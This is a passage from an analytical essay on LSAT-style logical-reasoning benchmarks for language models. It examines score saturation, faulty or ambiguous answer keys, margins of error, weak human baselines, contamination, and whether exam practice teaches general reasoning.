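A second section of argument questions replaced the logic games. Each LSAT also has an unscored section for trying out new questions, which now contains only argument or reading questions, according to Krinsky in *Practice Tests for August 2024 and beyond now available on LSAC's LawHub*. LSAC is therefore no longer testing new games on candidates, even for later use. So the April 2025 LSAT, though useful as a fresh test of arguments, has no games on which to test models.

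LSAC publishes only one past test a year, so it probably still has unpublished logic games. Testing reasoning models on those games would give the best evidence of whether their high scores depend on having seen the published ones in training, but no such results seem to exist.

Newly generated puzzles are the next best test. *SATBench* (2025) turns logical formulas into stories with conditions and asks whether any arrangement satisfies them all. GPT-4o then checks each model's written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did best on this check, with valid reasoning 76.2 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini was 2.5 points behind, although it gave more right answers. R1 can't have memorised these puzzles, so it must be able to work through many constraint problems it has never seen.

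In the same experiment, a right answer was not always evidence of sound reasoning, because models often said correctly that a puzzle had a solution without finding one. For Claude 3.7, the share of sound reasoning on solvable puzzles was about 37 percentage points below the share of right answers, compared with about 5 points on puzzles with no solution. LSAT games are less open to this shortcut because the model has to choose among five options. New games in that format would make a better test, and a solver could check beforehand that each question had exactly one right answer.

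## Why scores bunch together below 100 per cent

The best AR-LSAT scores level off at about 96 per cent because some questions are faulty. Scores on other sets of exam questions also level off, but at very different percentages.

| Test | Models | Score (%) | Questions | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 LSAT | Six large models | 92–100 | 77 | up to 6 |
| ReClor, validation split | QwQ-32B | 93.8 | 500 | 2.1 |
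| LogiQA 2.0, test split | QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 1,572 | 1.7 |
| LogiEval | Seven models, May 2025 | 78.7–81.4 | 6,235 | 1.0 |
| Probably the LogiEval questions | Twelve models, May 2026 | 78.5–83.0 | 6,235 | 1.0 |

The ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 scores come from *GLoRE*, in which Liu and colleagues tested QwQ-32B in April 2025. Newer scores are scarce because the largest developers don't report them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official publications up to August 2025, and neither ReClor nor LogiQA is among them. It also found that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it.

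Deveci and Ataman count a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80 per cent, and 27 of the 52 benchmarks met that threshold. By that rule, LogiEval was saturated in the paper that introduced it. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for question quality. If many questions are faulty, 80 per cent may be close to the best possible score, while a test with sound questions can still separate models that score above 90.

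### A score from ten questions

In their 2026 study of twelve models, Liu and colleagues cite a 90 per cent score by OpenAI's o1 on LogiQA as a sign of saturation. The figure comes from *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition* (Latif, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested o1-preview, an early version of the model, and reported a sample size of 10.

*A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, lists ten LogiQA questions and marks nine of the answers right. Latif and colleagues describe ten trials with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is exactly the standard error of nine right answers out of ten. The trials were therefore probably those ten questions.

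Even o1-preview's score of nine out of ten is doubtful. The model received full marks on a question about Chinese buyers of American homes although, according to the written assessment, it did not pick the best argument. Two other questions, both about students at Peking University, have the same four options and may be one question entered twice. Even if the score is correct, the model's accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from about 55 to over 99 per cent.

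Latif and colleagues compare this score with that of 651 people, but LogiQA's human score comes from three postgraduates. They may have mistaken the number of questions in the released test split, which is 651, for the number of people.

### Different scores for the same model

GPT-4 scored 72.25 per cent on LogiQA 2.0 in *GLoRE* but only 52.30 in the robustness study by Bao and colleagues. The studies used different splits (test and validation), but that can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-3.5 scored about the same in both (52.37 and 50.94). GPT-4's scores on ReClor were also about the same (87.20 and 87.35). The most likely cause is a difference in the instructions for LogiQA 2.0 or in how the program read GPT-4's answers. The higher score seems more reliable, since Bao and colleagues' results for shuffled LogiQA 2.0 questions already suggested a faulty file.

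*GLoRE* reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.88 per cent on ReClor, nine points below GPT-4. Yet R1 correctly answered all 50 argument questions on the April 2025 LSAT, and ReClor consists largely of older questions of that kind. R1 probably lost points on ReClor because the evaluation program cut off or misread some of its long answers.

R1's score on Chinese exam arguments also varies. It scored 71.63 per cent on LogiQA22, the set of 2022 civil-service questions, and 81.20 per cent on the argument questions in LogiEval. QwQ-32B scored 86.30 and 88.19 per cent. The two sets probably contain the same questions, because each has 1,354 and several researchers worked on both projects. If so, a change in procedure moved R1's score by almost ten points, which is more than the gap between most current models.

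### How finely a benchmark can rank models

Even with a perfect procedure, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For QwQ-32B on ReClor this gives 1.96 × √(0.9376 × 0.0624 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points either way. (The score can't come from a single run on all 500 questions, because 93.76 per cent of 500 is 468.8. It could be an average of five runs, or 466 right answers out of 497 if the program failed to read three.)

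The margin of error for the difference between two models is larger, because both scores are uncertain. If another model scored 92 per cent on the same split, the difference would be 1.8 points, with a margin of 3.2 points. By this calculation, reliably separating two models one point apart at this level would take about 4,500 questions, nine times as many as the split contains.

Comparing the models question by question is more precise, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose the first model is right on 15 questions that the second misses, and the second is right on 6 that the first misses. The first model leads by nine questions, and the margin is 1.96 × √(15 + 6), which is also about nine, so this lead of 1.8 points just reaches the usual standard of evidence. But papers usually publish only the overall scores, so readers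 can't make this comparison.

### Whom the models are beating

The human scores are much less precise. The margin of error of about nine points on ReClor's 63 per cent assumes that all 100 answers are independent, but each of the ten students answered ten questions, so one weak student lowers the score on all ten. If the students' abilities typically differed by 15 points from the average, the margin would be about 13 points.

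Each question also went to only one student, so nobody can tell from these results whether a wrong answer came from a hard question, a faulty question or a weak student. Yu and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the highest possible score was 100 per cent, on the grounds that the dataset contains no ambiguous questions.

Liu and colleagues had three postgraduates answer 500 LogiQA test questions. Their average score was 86 per cent. The paper also gives a "ceiling" of 95 per cent, which counts a question as right if any of the three answered it correctly. Three people guessing at random would reach 58 per cent by this measure. A fair comparison with this ceiling would also give the model three attempts at each question.

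The ceiling is more useful as a check on the questions. If the three students had each missed 14 per cent of the questions independently, all three would have missed the same question only once or twice in 500. In fact, all three missed the same 25 or so questions, which must be unusually hard, unclear or wrongly marked.

The LSAT has a far better human baseline, because LSAC compares each score with those of real candidates. LogiEval also uses candidates' past results, which put human accuracy on its argument questions at 85.2 per cent. The seven models scored between 81.2 and 89.9 per cent on these questions, close to the average candidate. On ReClor, however, QwQ-32B was 30 points ahead of the students. Exam candidates have usually prepared, which may explain part of the difference.

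### Seven models near 80 per cent

LogiEval has ten kinds of question, and the seven models' scores differed widely on some of them. Grok 3 scored 91.67 per cent on artificial-language questions, which involve working out the meaning of invented words, while QwQ-32B scored 54.52 per cent. On syllogisms, where a conclusion has to follow from statements about "all" or "some" members of a group, Grok 3 scored 51.86 per cent and QwQ-32B 73.46 per cent. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* describes Grok 3's syllogism score as near random, but guessing among five options would give 20 per cent.

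These differences barely affect the totals, because the two kinds together make up only 8 per cent of the benchmark. Another 55 per cent are textual entailment questions, which ask whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. All seven models scored between 75 and 84 per cent on those, which keeps their totals close together.

The models' ranking is unreliable. The table compares the published totals with two others calculated from the paper's scores, one from the scores for each question type and one from the scores for each reasoning type, both weighted by the number of questions.

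| Model | Published total | From kinds of question | From types of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.8 | 79.1 | 80.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| o4-mini | 79.8 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Grok 3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 78.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.7 | 82.5 | 76.9 |

The three columns should agree apart from rounding, but Qwen3-235B comes last in two and first in the other. The counts for the ten kinds of question add up to ten more than the stated 6,235, which could change a total by only 0.2 points. All the totals are still fairly close to 80 per cent, so the bunching doesn't depend on which column is right.

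The paper's scores for the ten kinds of question imply that all seven models missed at most 907 questions in common, or 14.5 per cent, yet it reports 18.3 per cent, or about 1,141. Any question that all seven missed must be among those missed by the best model for that kind. The best score on textual entailment was 83.77 per cent, so that model missed 552 of 3,402 questions. The same calculation gives 137 argument questions, 82 syllogisms, 70 questions about judging a situation and 66 of the other kinds. The true total is probably below 907, since other models will have answered some of these questions correctly.

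### Faulty questions or real difficulty

By the published totals, each model missed between 19 and 21 per cent of LogiEval, but the models can have missed at most 14.5 per cent in common. So at least four to seven percentage points of each model's losses came from questions that another model answered in line with the key. When the key is wrong, strong models should tend to agree on a different answer and all lose the point, but errors of that kind can't explain these losses.

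Models may reasonably choose different answers to an ambiguous question, but only one is marked correct. One LogiQA question defines children's products as products intended for play or use by children aged 12 or under. The official answer is comic books for children of about ten, but the options also include milk powder for infants, which fits the definition too unless eating something doesn't count as using it.

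Readers can also dispute textual entailment labels, because the right label can depend on what they may assume. LogiEval's instructions to annotators give "Penguins fly" as an invalid conclusion from "All birds fly". Someone who takes it as given that penguins are birds would call the conclusion valid, and someone who doesn't could also choose "uncertain". LogiEval's answer keys come from the exams, so this example doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

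Translation can also damage a question, though not in LogiEval, which keeps the original Chinese and English. One LogiQA question is about four districts around a park. The English version places the districts "in the southeast and northwest", but the original probably puts one in each direction, since Chinese commonly lists the directions as east, south, west and north. The question also says that the administrative district is southwest of the cultural one, which is southeast of the leisure one. With one district on each side of the park, leisure must be in the north, culture in the east, administration in the south and business in the west, so the right option is that the park is north of the administrative district. The English wording doesn't give this layout, but o1-preview still chose the right option.

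o1-preview may also have been marked wrong unfairly on another question, in which the candidate must work out the ages and jobs of three colleagues sitting in a row. In o1-preview's restatement of the rules, someone to the right of a 24-year-old is 20, someone to the left of the accountant is a salesperson, and someone to the right of a salesperson is also a salesperson. o1-preview chose a 20-year-old accountant and two 24-year-old salespeople. In the official answer, one of the salespeople is 20. Both answers satisfy these rules if the accountant sits on the far right and a 24-year-old sits on the far left, so a rule was probably lost, either in translation or in the model's restatement.

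Translation faults seem to have affected the 2020 English version of LogiQA more than the retranslated LogiQA 2.0. GPT-4 did much better in Chinese than in English on the original, but slightly better in English on LogiQA 2.0. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 14 per cent of questions that QwQ-32B got wrong on LogiQA 2.0.

Wrong keys probably don't explain most of the lost points either. Only 5 per cent of the LogiQA questions they tried were missed by all three postgraduates, and some of those must have been hard rather than wrongly keyed. One of the three could have matched a wrong key by mistake, so the share of wrong keys might be a little above 5 per cent. If wrong keys are no more common in LogiQA 2.0, most of QwQ-32B's lost points came from ambiguous questions, mistakes in reasoning or answers that the program misread.

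LSAT results suggest that carefully edited argument questions are no longer hard for the best models. LSAC can use the test's unscored section to find faulty questions before they count. LogiEval's questions come from public practice materials, whose publishers may not check them as carefully. R1 scored 100 per cent on 50 LSAT arguments and 81.2 per cent on LogiEval's, and the gap could partly reflect this difference in checking. Chinese civil-service arguments may also be harder for models, and the two sets contain different mixes of questions.

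If the remaining questions were difficult but sound, newer models should be solving more of them. Yet none of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 scored above 83 per cent. This would be good evidence that the questions are the main obstacle if the scores were more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 has exactly the same score, 79.06 per cent, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had on LogiEval a year earlier, so someone may have copied the old figure. R1's score is also unchanged, and the other ten are all whole or half percentages. Those ten may be rounded, or they may come from a sample of 200 questions, where each question is worth half a point. With a sample that small, the margin of error would be more than five points either way, which could hide real progress.

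### LogiEval-Hard

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* selects a harder subset of LogiEval to separate models better. The subset contains the 1,617 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small reasoning model, got wrong at least twice in three attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 37.97 per cent of these correctly. The paper describes this figure as an average over all the models, but its table of results covers only Gemini.

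The paper also states that Gemini failed on 82.3 per cent of the questions the small model got wrong, but Gemini's 37.97 per cent accuracy on those questions means it failed on 62 per cent. The higher figure may instead be the share of Gemini's errors that fall within this subset, which is about 84 per cent across the whole benchmark. Gemini scored about 96 per cent on the other questions. The small model's failures are therefore a good guide to where a larger model will lose points, but they don't show why.

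Selecting the questions a model fails also selects faulty questions. If 3 per cent of LogiEval's answer keys were wrong, 187 questions would be affected. A model that reasons well would be marked wrong on nearly all of them, so nearly all would enter the subset and make up almost 12 per cent of it. Other questions enter by chance. A question that the small model answers correctly six times out of ten still has a 35 per cent chance of being selected.

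Gemini did worse than guessing on two kinds of question in the subset, scoring 28 per cent on textual entailment, which has three labels, and 16 per cent on syllogisms with five options. The researchers had not used Gemini to select the questions, so bad luck in the selection can't have pushed its score below chance. It must often have chosen the same answers as the small model, even though the answer key marked them wrong. The researchers attribute such shared failures to basic limits on how models reason, but two models that reasoned correctly would also agree if the key were wrong.

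Candidates' results could help distinguish these explanations. The paper compares human and model accuracy in a five-row table, where each row appears to cover one question that all seven models answered. On one question, 63 per cent of people chose the official answer and none of the models did. This looks like a real weakness in the models, since most people agreed with the official answer. On another, only 31 per cent of people and none of the models chose the official answer, so an error in the answer itself is more plausible. LogiEval's data include human accuracy rates, so researchers could extend this comparison to the rest of LogiEval-Hard and have experts recheck the questions where people and models both reject the official answer.

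## What a high score can show

Even if every faulty question were repaired, a score of 94 per cent would show only that a model chose the official answer to most of a few hundred questions. People usually want to know whether the model can reason, and concluding that it can takes two inferences. The first is from these questions to new questions of the same kind, and the second is from questions of that kind to logical reasoning in general. Test contamination undermines the first inference, while task exposure mainly undermines the second.

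### From one question to reasoning in general

Liu and colleagues print a LogiQA question about a factory. None of the employees who live in dormitory area A are textile workers, and the conclusion is that some employees in workshop B do not live in area A. The candidate has to find the missing premise, which is that some textile workers work in workshop B. The conclusion follows because those workers can't live in area A.

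A model that has memorised this answer may fail the same question when it is reworded to be about chefs and parking spaces. One trained on hundreds of arguments with "none" and "some" would probably answer the reworded question correctly, but it might miss the same gap in a ten-page report without answer options. If a model works out what an argument needs, it should handle the original question, the reworded one and the report.

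The inference to new questions therefore needs results on new questions, such as a fresh exam. Without them, one can at least estimate how much damage contamination would do. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, then:

score = m + (1 − m) × a, so a = (score − m) / (1 − m)

QwQ-32B scored 93.8 per cent on ReClor's validation split. If it had memorised half of the answers, its accuracy on the rest would be about 88 per cent. With 80 per cent memorised, it would be 69 per cent, and with 90 per cent memorised, 38 per cent. This assumes that the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the others. A very high score can therefore show that a model does well on questions it has not memorised even if much of the test is contaminated, but not if it has memorised nearly all of the test.

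To conclude from a high score that a model reasons well in general, we need results on tasks that look different from exam questions. A new LSAT isn't enough, because a model trained on thousands of old LSAT questions may do well on it and on little else. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, and contrast it with "comprehension", or answering from learned associations. They give examples of both from ReClor, so in their view a ReClor score mixes the two. Enough practice can turn reasoning into comprehension, as they argue about maths problems. This also happens to people. A logic teacher sees the missing premise in the factory question at once, and few would say that the teacher reasons worse than a student who has to work it out.

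Chung and colleagues tried to find out how much logic the questions require by telling GPT-3.5 to answer without logical reasoning. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 57.3 to 59.8 per cent on ReClor and from 51.9 to 53.2 on LogiQA 2.0. Chance could explain gains of that size. It is less likely to explain the rise from 15.9 to 20.7 on LogiQA 2.0 under a stricter measure, which counts a question only if the model gets it right with the options in four different orders. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that other skills contribute a lot to the scores. But a model can't switch off its reasoning on request, and GPT-3.5 reasoned badly enough that trying to reason may have lowered its scores.

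### What validates the LSAT for people

Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. For the LSAT, the modest conclusion is that an applicant with a higher score will probably get better first-year law school grades. LSAC, which runs the test, regularly compares scores with grades. According to its *LSAT Validity*, LSAC made the comparisons a permanent service in 1968 and gives each participating school a report on its own students.

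LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) reports average correlations with first-year law school grades across 154 schools in the latest study. The correlation was 0.42 for LSAT scores, 0.24 for undergraduate grades and 0.50 for the two combined, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.42 gives 0.18, so differences in LSAT scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation in first-year grades.

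That figure understates how useful the test is for choosing among applicants. A law school mostly admits people with similar scores, and no measure can predict much among people who hardly differ on it, a problem called restriction of range. When LSAC corrects for this, the correlation rises to 0.60, or 36 per cent of the variation, although the correction relies on an estimate of how rejected applicants would have done. The test also predicts much better at some schools than at others, with uncorrected correlations ranging from 0.15 to 0.61.

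Undergraduate grades show something like saturation. Between the 2016 and 2025 studies, the average rose from 3.34 to 3.56 on a scale that normally ends at 4, and the spread between schools narrowed. LSAC concludes that strong students are now hard to tell apart by their grades. LSAT scores also rose over this period, but they did not bunch together.

### Why this does not carry over to models

The correlation between people's LSAT scores and their first-year law school grades would not apply to models. The LSAT doesn't test contract law or legal essay writing. It presumably predicts grades because people who can find the flaw in a short argument also tend to read carefully, remember what they read and write clearly, and these abilities may not go together in a model.

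A model can be good at one skill and much weaker at another, even when people who have one usually have both. DeBERTa beat graduate students on ReClor but did badly on LogiQA, and GPT-4 could handle most LSAT arguments but far fewer logic games. No one could have predicted either gap from how people perform.

Researchers could validate a benchmark for models directly by testing many models on work that matters, such as finding the weak point in a real legal brief, and checking whether their benchmark scores predict the results. Nobody seems to have done this for ReClor, LogiQA or AR-LSAT.

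Deveci and Ataman found that when a new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google improves on one benchmark, it usually improves on others meant to test the same type of reasoning. This could be because the benchmarks measure a common skill or because developers train for all of them. They also observe that scores often drop when a harder benchmark appears, and suspect that earlier gains were partly specific to the old tests. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, since a harder test should produce lower scores anyway.

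Saturation makes validation even harder. If all the leading models score between 92 and 100 per cent, their scores vary too little to predict much about how the models differ elsewhere.

### How much coaching helps people

LSAC encourages candidates to practise and provides full past tests for free. LSAC's *Reasons why some people consider retaking the LSAT* puts the average gain on a second attempt in the same year at 2 to 3 points on the 120–180 scale. Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*, report an average gain of 2.39 points for second attempts in 2024–25. Some of that gain would probably occur without practice, because people who had a bad day are more likely to retake the test.

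*LSAT Takers and Khan Academy Preparation* (Dustman, Camilli and Gallagher, 2021) examines candidates who used free practice material on the teaching website Khan Academy. It adjusts for age, undergraduate grades and whether they had received a federal grant for poorer students.

| Comparison | Difference in LSAT points | In standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second attempt and first attempt | 2.4 | 0.22 |
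| 47 hours of practice and 26 minutes | 4.3 | 0.40 |
| Nine or ten practice exams and none | 7.3 | 0.68 |

An improvement of 0.68 standard deviations would take a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. But Dustman and colleagues did not randomly assign people to practise, and those who sit through ten practice exams are probably more motivated in other ways. The formula they fitted uses the logarithm of practice time, so their result that 1.7 of the 4.3 points come by the third hour isn't independent evidence that the first hours help most.

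Simpler comparisons give smaller effects. WTOP, a news outlet, reports that candidates who used official materials, other books or commercial courses scored about 2.1 points higher than those who didn't.

Models can train on many more questions than people practise on. Ten LSATs of that period contain about 1,000 questions, whereas ReClor's training split has 4,638, and a model that scores answer options typically goes through them many times. The gains can also look larger. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, gained 19 percentage points on school reading exams, although percentage points and LSAT points aren't directly comparable.

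Practice and repetition may make a human score slightly less informative. In LSAC's latest study, candidates' average scores over all attempts had a correlation of 0.42 with first-year grades, compared with 0.38 for their highest scores. The best attempt probably includes some luck, and perhaps some familiarity with the test that doesn't help in law school. A leaderboard that lists each system's best run has the same weakness.

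Two experiments tested whether LSAT practice helps people with other tasks. In *Characterizing Behavioral and Brain Changes Associated with Practicing Reasoning Skills*, about 25 people prepared for the LSAT for three months while a similar group did not. The LSAT group became faster and more accurate at transitive inference (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C) in a task with pictures of coloured balls. But the preparation gave them no clear advantage over the other group in working memory, processing speed or puzzles about patterns of shapes.

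*Eye gaze patterns reveal how reasoning skills improve with experience* compared people who practised logic games with people who practised the LSAT's reading section. Practising the games improved a combined score on four reasoning tests that looked nothing like the LSAT. The researchers call this "moderate transfer". Human practice on exam questions seems to help with some tasks that have a similar underlying structure, but it doesn't improve thinking in general. It would be unreasonable to require broader transfer from models than from people before counting their practice as learning.

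### Training on one task and testing on another

The most direct test of whether practice teaches a model to reason is to train it on one set of questions and test it on another. Liu and colleagues did this when they introduced LogiQA. They trained RoBERTa on other questions and tested it on LogiQA's, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

| RoBERTa's training | LogiQA validation split | LogiQA test split |
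| --- | --- | --- |
| RACE (school reading exams) | 29.19 | 26.86 |
| COSMOS (everyday common sense) | 25.14 | 28.73 |
| LogiQA | 35.85 | 35.31 |
| RACE, then LogiQA | 34.60 | 35.07 |
| COSMOS, then LogiQA | 36.44 | 35.11 |

Trained on RACE or COSMOS alone, RoBERTa barely beat guessing on LogiQA, and which dataset helped more depended on the split. Adding either to LogiQA's own training questions made no real difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that LogiQA poses very different challenges from existing datasets. They may be right, but RoBERTa learned so little from LogiQA itself that it might not have benefited from any training. The experiment also tests only transfer to LogiQA, not from it. Supporting the claim that a high LogiQA score reflects general reasoning would require showing that training on LogiQA improves a model's performance on something else.

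In the closest result of that kind, fine-tuning UnifiedQA on ReClor made it much worse at answering Kawabata and Sugawara's questions about the reasons behind the answers.

Training on material that doesn't come from exams avoids some of these problems. In *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models*, Jiao, Teng and colleagues (2023) adapted MERIt's Wikipedia method to general models and called the result LogicLLM. MERIt trained models to pick out the sentence that directly links two names. In LogicLLM, the model learns to write that sentence from others that link the names indirectly, and to write the indirect sentences from the direct one. They then tested the models without fine-tuning them on exam questions. The table gives test scores before and after LogicLLM training.

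| Model | ReClor | LogiQA 2.0 | RACE | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 30.3 → 31.0 | 28.1 → 28.6 | 32.3 → 37.9 | 33.3 → 34.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 33.5 → 36.3 | 32.1 → 34.0 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 41.1 → 43.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 50.3 → 54.4 | 41.6 → 42.6 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 54.3 → 54.4 |

None of the scores fell, so the models didn't lose other skills. But the weakest model made the largest gain, and it was on RACE, which requires the least logic. That looks more like better reading, or better handling of multiple-choice questions, than better logic. The training also included more ordinary Wikipedia text for the LLaMA models, and there is no comparison with models that received only that text.

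Jiao and colleagues did include such a comparison for FLAN-T5-11B, a Google model. Its ReClor score rose from 59.9 to 61.1 per cent with the logic training, but it reached 60.5 per cent with more of its ordinary instruction data alone. The logic examples therefore added 0.6 percentage points on ReClor, and they added 0.4 on LogiQA 2.0.

Later studies use reinforcement learning to train models on generated problems. *SATQuest* (2025) describes models that practised on sets of logical conditions. Some had to find values that satisfy every condition, and one had to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Practice carried over to problems of different complexity, and practice on one type of problem could help with another without the reverse being true. This is evidence of learning, because a program can generate problems that a model has never seen. But all the problems come from formulas, so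 the result doesn't show whether the same practice would help with an everyday argument, such as one about headlights.

*LFC-DA* comes closer to ordinary language. Besides ReClor and LogiQA, it includes tests of whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing. However, the models are fine-tuned a second time before these tests, which makes it harder to tell what the artificial logic examples contributed.

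A better experiment would train one copy of a current reasoning model on old LSAT arguments and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test both on disputes in contracts or scientific papers. If only the first copy improved, exam practice would have taught it something that applies beyond the exam.

### When practice is fair

Some people regard training on exam questions as ordinary learning, while others say it makes a fixed public test meaningless. Both are partly right, because they are thinking of different uses of the questions.

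Unlimited practice doesn't undermine the LSAT, because candidates face questions they haven't seen before. Even if they work through every published paper, they can only improve by getting better at that kind of question or at taking the test. Training a model on ReClor's training split is the same sort of practice, and a good score on a fresh exam would be fair evidence that it worked. A good score on ReClor's own test split is weaker evidence, because the answers have been in circulation for years.

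Practice also affects comparisons. LSAC calculates its correlations from real students, many of whom have prepared. Nearly half of candidates told LSAC they had used Khan Academy. The meaning of an LSAT score therefore already includes the typical effect of coaching. Models have no typical amount of preparation, so the same score can mean something different for each model.

### What the remedies fix

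Researchers have proposed several ways to make scores meaningful again. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden answers | Training or tuning on the answer file | Answers published elsewhere |
| Private questions | Copies of the test on the web | Practice on similar questions, and errors that outsiders can't check |
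| A new exam each year | Memorised answers, until the exam is published | Practice on older exams, and changes in difficulty |
| Generated questions | Memorised answers, if each test uses new questions | Practice on the generator's patterns, and distance from real arguments |
| Equal task training | Unequal practice before a comparison | Test contamination |

Hidden answers protect a benchmark less than they did in 2020. ReClor's test answers are still private, but its test questions are public, and a developer could now train on answers generated by a model that scores above 90 per cent.

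Web crawls don't reach private questions, such as those from the Spanish university-entrance exam that Sánchez Salido and colleagues used. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so they stay protected only if that company doesn't keep them for training.

Scores on new exams need to be adjusted for differences in difficulty. LSAC does this through equating, which Kelly and Morgan describe as a statistical procedure that makes scaled scores comparable across versions of the test. The Chinese questions in LogiQA22 had no such adjustment for models, which is one reason GPT-4's 14-point drop is hard to interpret.

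A program can generate new questions every time. For DivLogicEval, Chung and colleagues wrote one that combines three rules of logic, such as the rule that "if A or B, then C" implies "if A, then C". A solver checks which options follow. The program then replaces the letters with unrelated everyday sentences, so that common sense doesn't help. The test consists of the 900 questions, out of 12,589, that people checked by hand.

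To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, Chung and colleagues ask each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. If c is the number of right answers and p(o) is the share of the four answers that went to option o, the score for the question is:

(c / 4) × (1 + Σ p(o) log₄ p(o))

A model that is right every time scores 1, and one that picks each option once scores 0. A model that picks the right option twice and two wrong options once each scores 0.125, although its ordinary accuracy is 0.5.

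On ordinary accuracy, o1-preview scored 51.3 per cent and every other model scored below 36 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The o1-preview figure comes from only 40 questions, so its margin of error is about 15 points. Four graduate students averaged 86.7 per cent on 60 questions, but they had first passed a screening test in symbolic logic. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

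Chung and colleagues also trained LLaMA 2 on one of the collections that supplied the everyday sentences. Its score rose by 12.7 points on that collection but by only 1.2 on DivLogicEval, so knowing the sentences helps very little. Training on the other 11,689 questions from the same program would be a harder test, because with only three rules, a model might soon learn what the right options look like. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* similarly says that repetitive patterns make earlier rule-generated datasets less suitable for testing reasoning models.

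Jiang and Zhai make the inference from score to skill more explicit. They choose a family of problems, such as puzzles about people in a line, and state in advance what counts as competence. A model must answer correctly across equivalent wordings and lines of different lengths. Success then supports a clear conclusion about that family of problems only.

Equal task training requires access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and LogiQA has already proved a poor fit for it.

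Models may also soon reach high scores on new tests. Of the 25 benchmarks on which Deveci and Ataman found no score of 80 per cent, 23 had appeared in 2024 or 2025. The most informative design would combine several remedies, such as giving models equal practice on old exams and then testing them on a new one. This would address both memorised answers and unequal practice, but it would still test models only on exam questions.

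### What the old sets are still good for

ReClor, LogiQA and AR-LSAT can still distinguish between small models, which have plenty of room to improve. *VeriLogic* used LogiQA in 2026 to test training methods on models of four to eight billion parameters. Such comparisons are safest when every version starts from the same model, because all versions then begin with the same exposure to the benchmark.

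For the same reason, the old sets are useful as regression checks, which test whether a change has damaged a model. A developer might compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then test it on ReClor before and after. Any earlier exposure to the questions would be the same both times. A large drop in score would be a warning, although the model might have lost memorised answers rather than reasoning ability.

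ReClor also appears in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), which tests methods for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right. Testing these methods requires both right and wrong answers. QwQ-32B would give only about 31 wrong answers to the 500 questions in ReClor's validation split, and some of those may be marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, so weaker models are better suited to these tests.

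Low scores remain informative too, because exposure usually raises scores. If a new model gets only half of ReClor right, it probably would not have done better without exposure. The model either reasons badly about these arguments or has trouble with the format, and its written answers should help show which.
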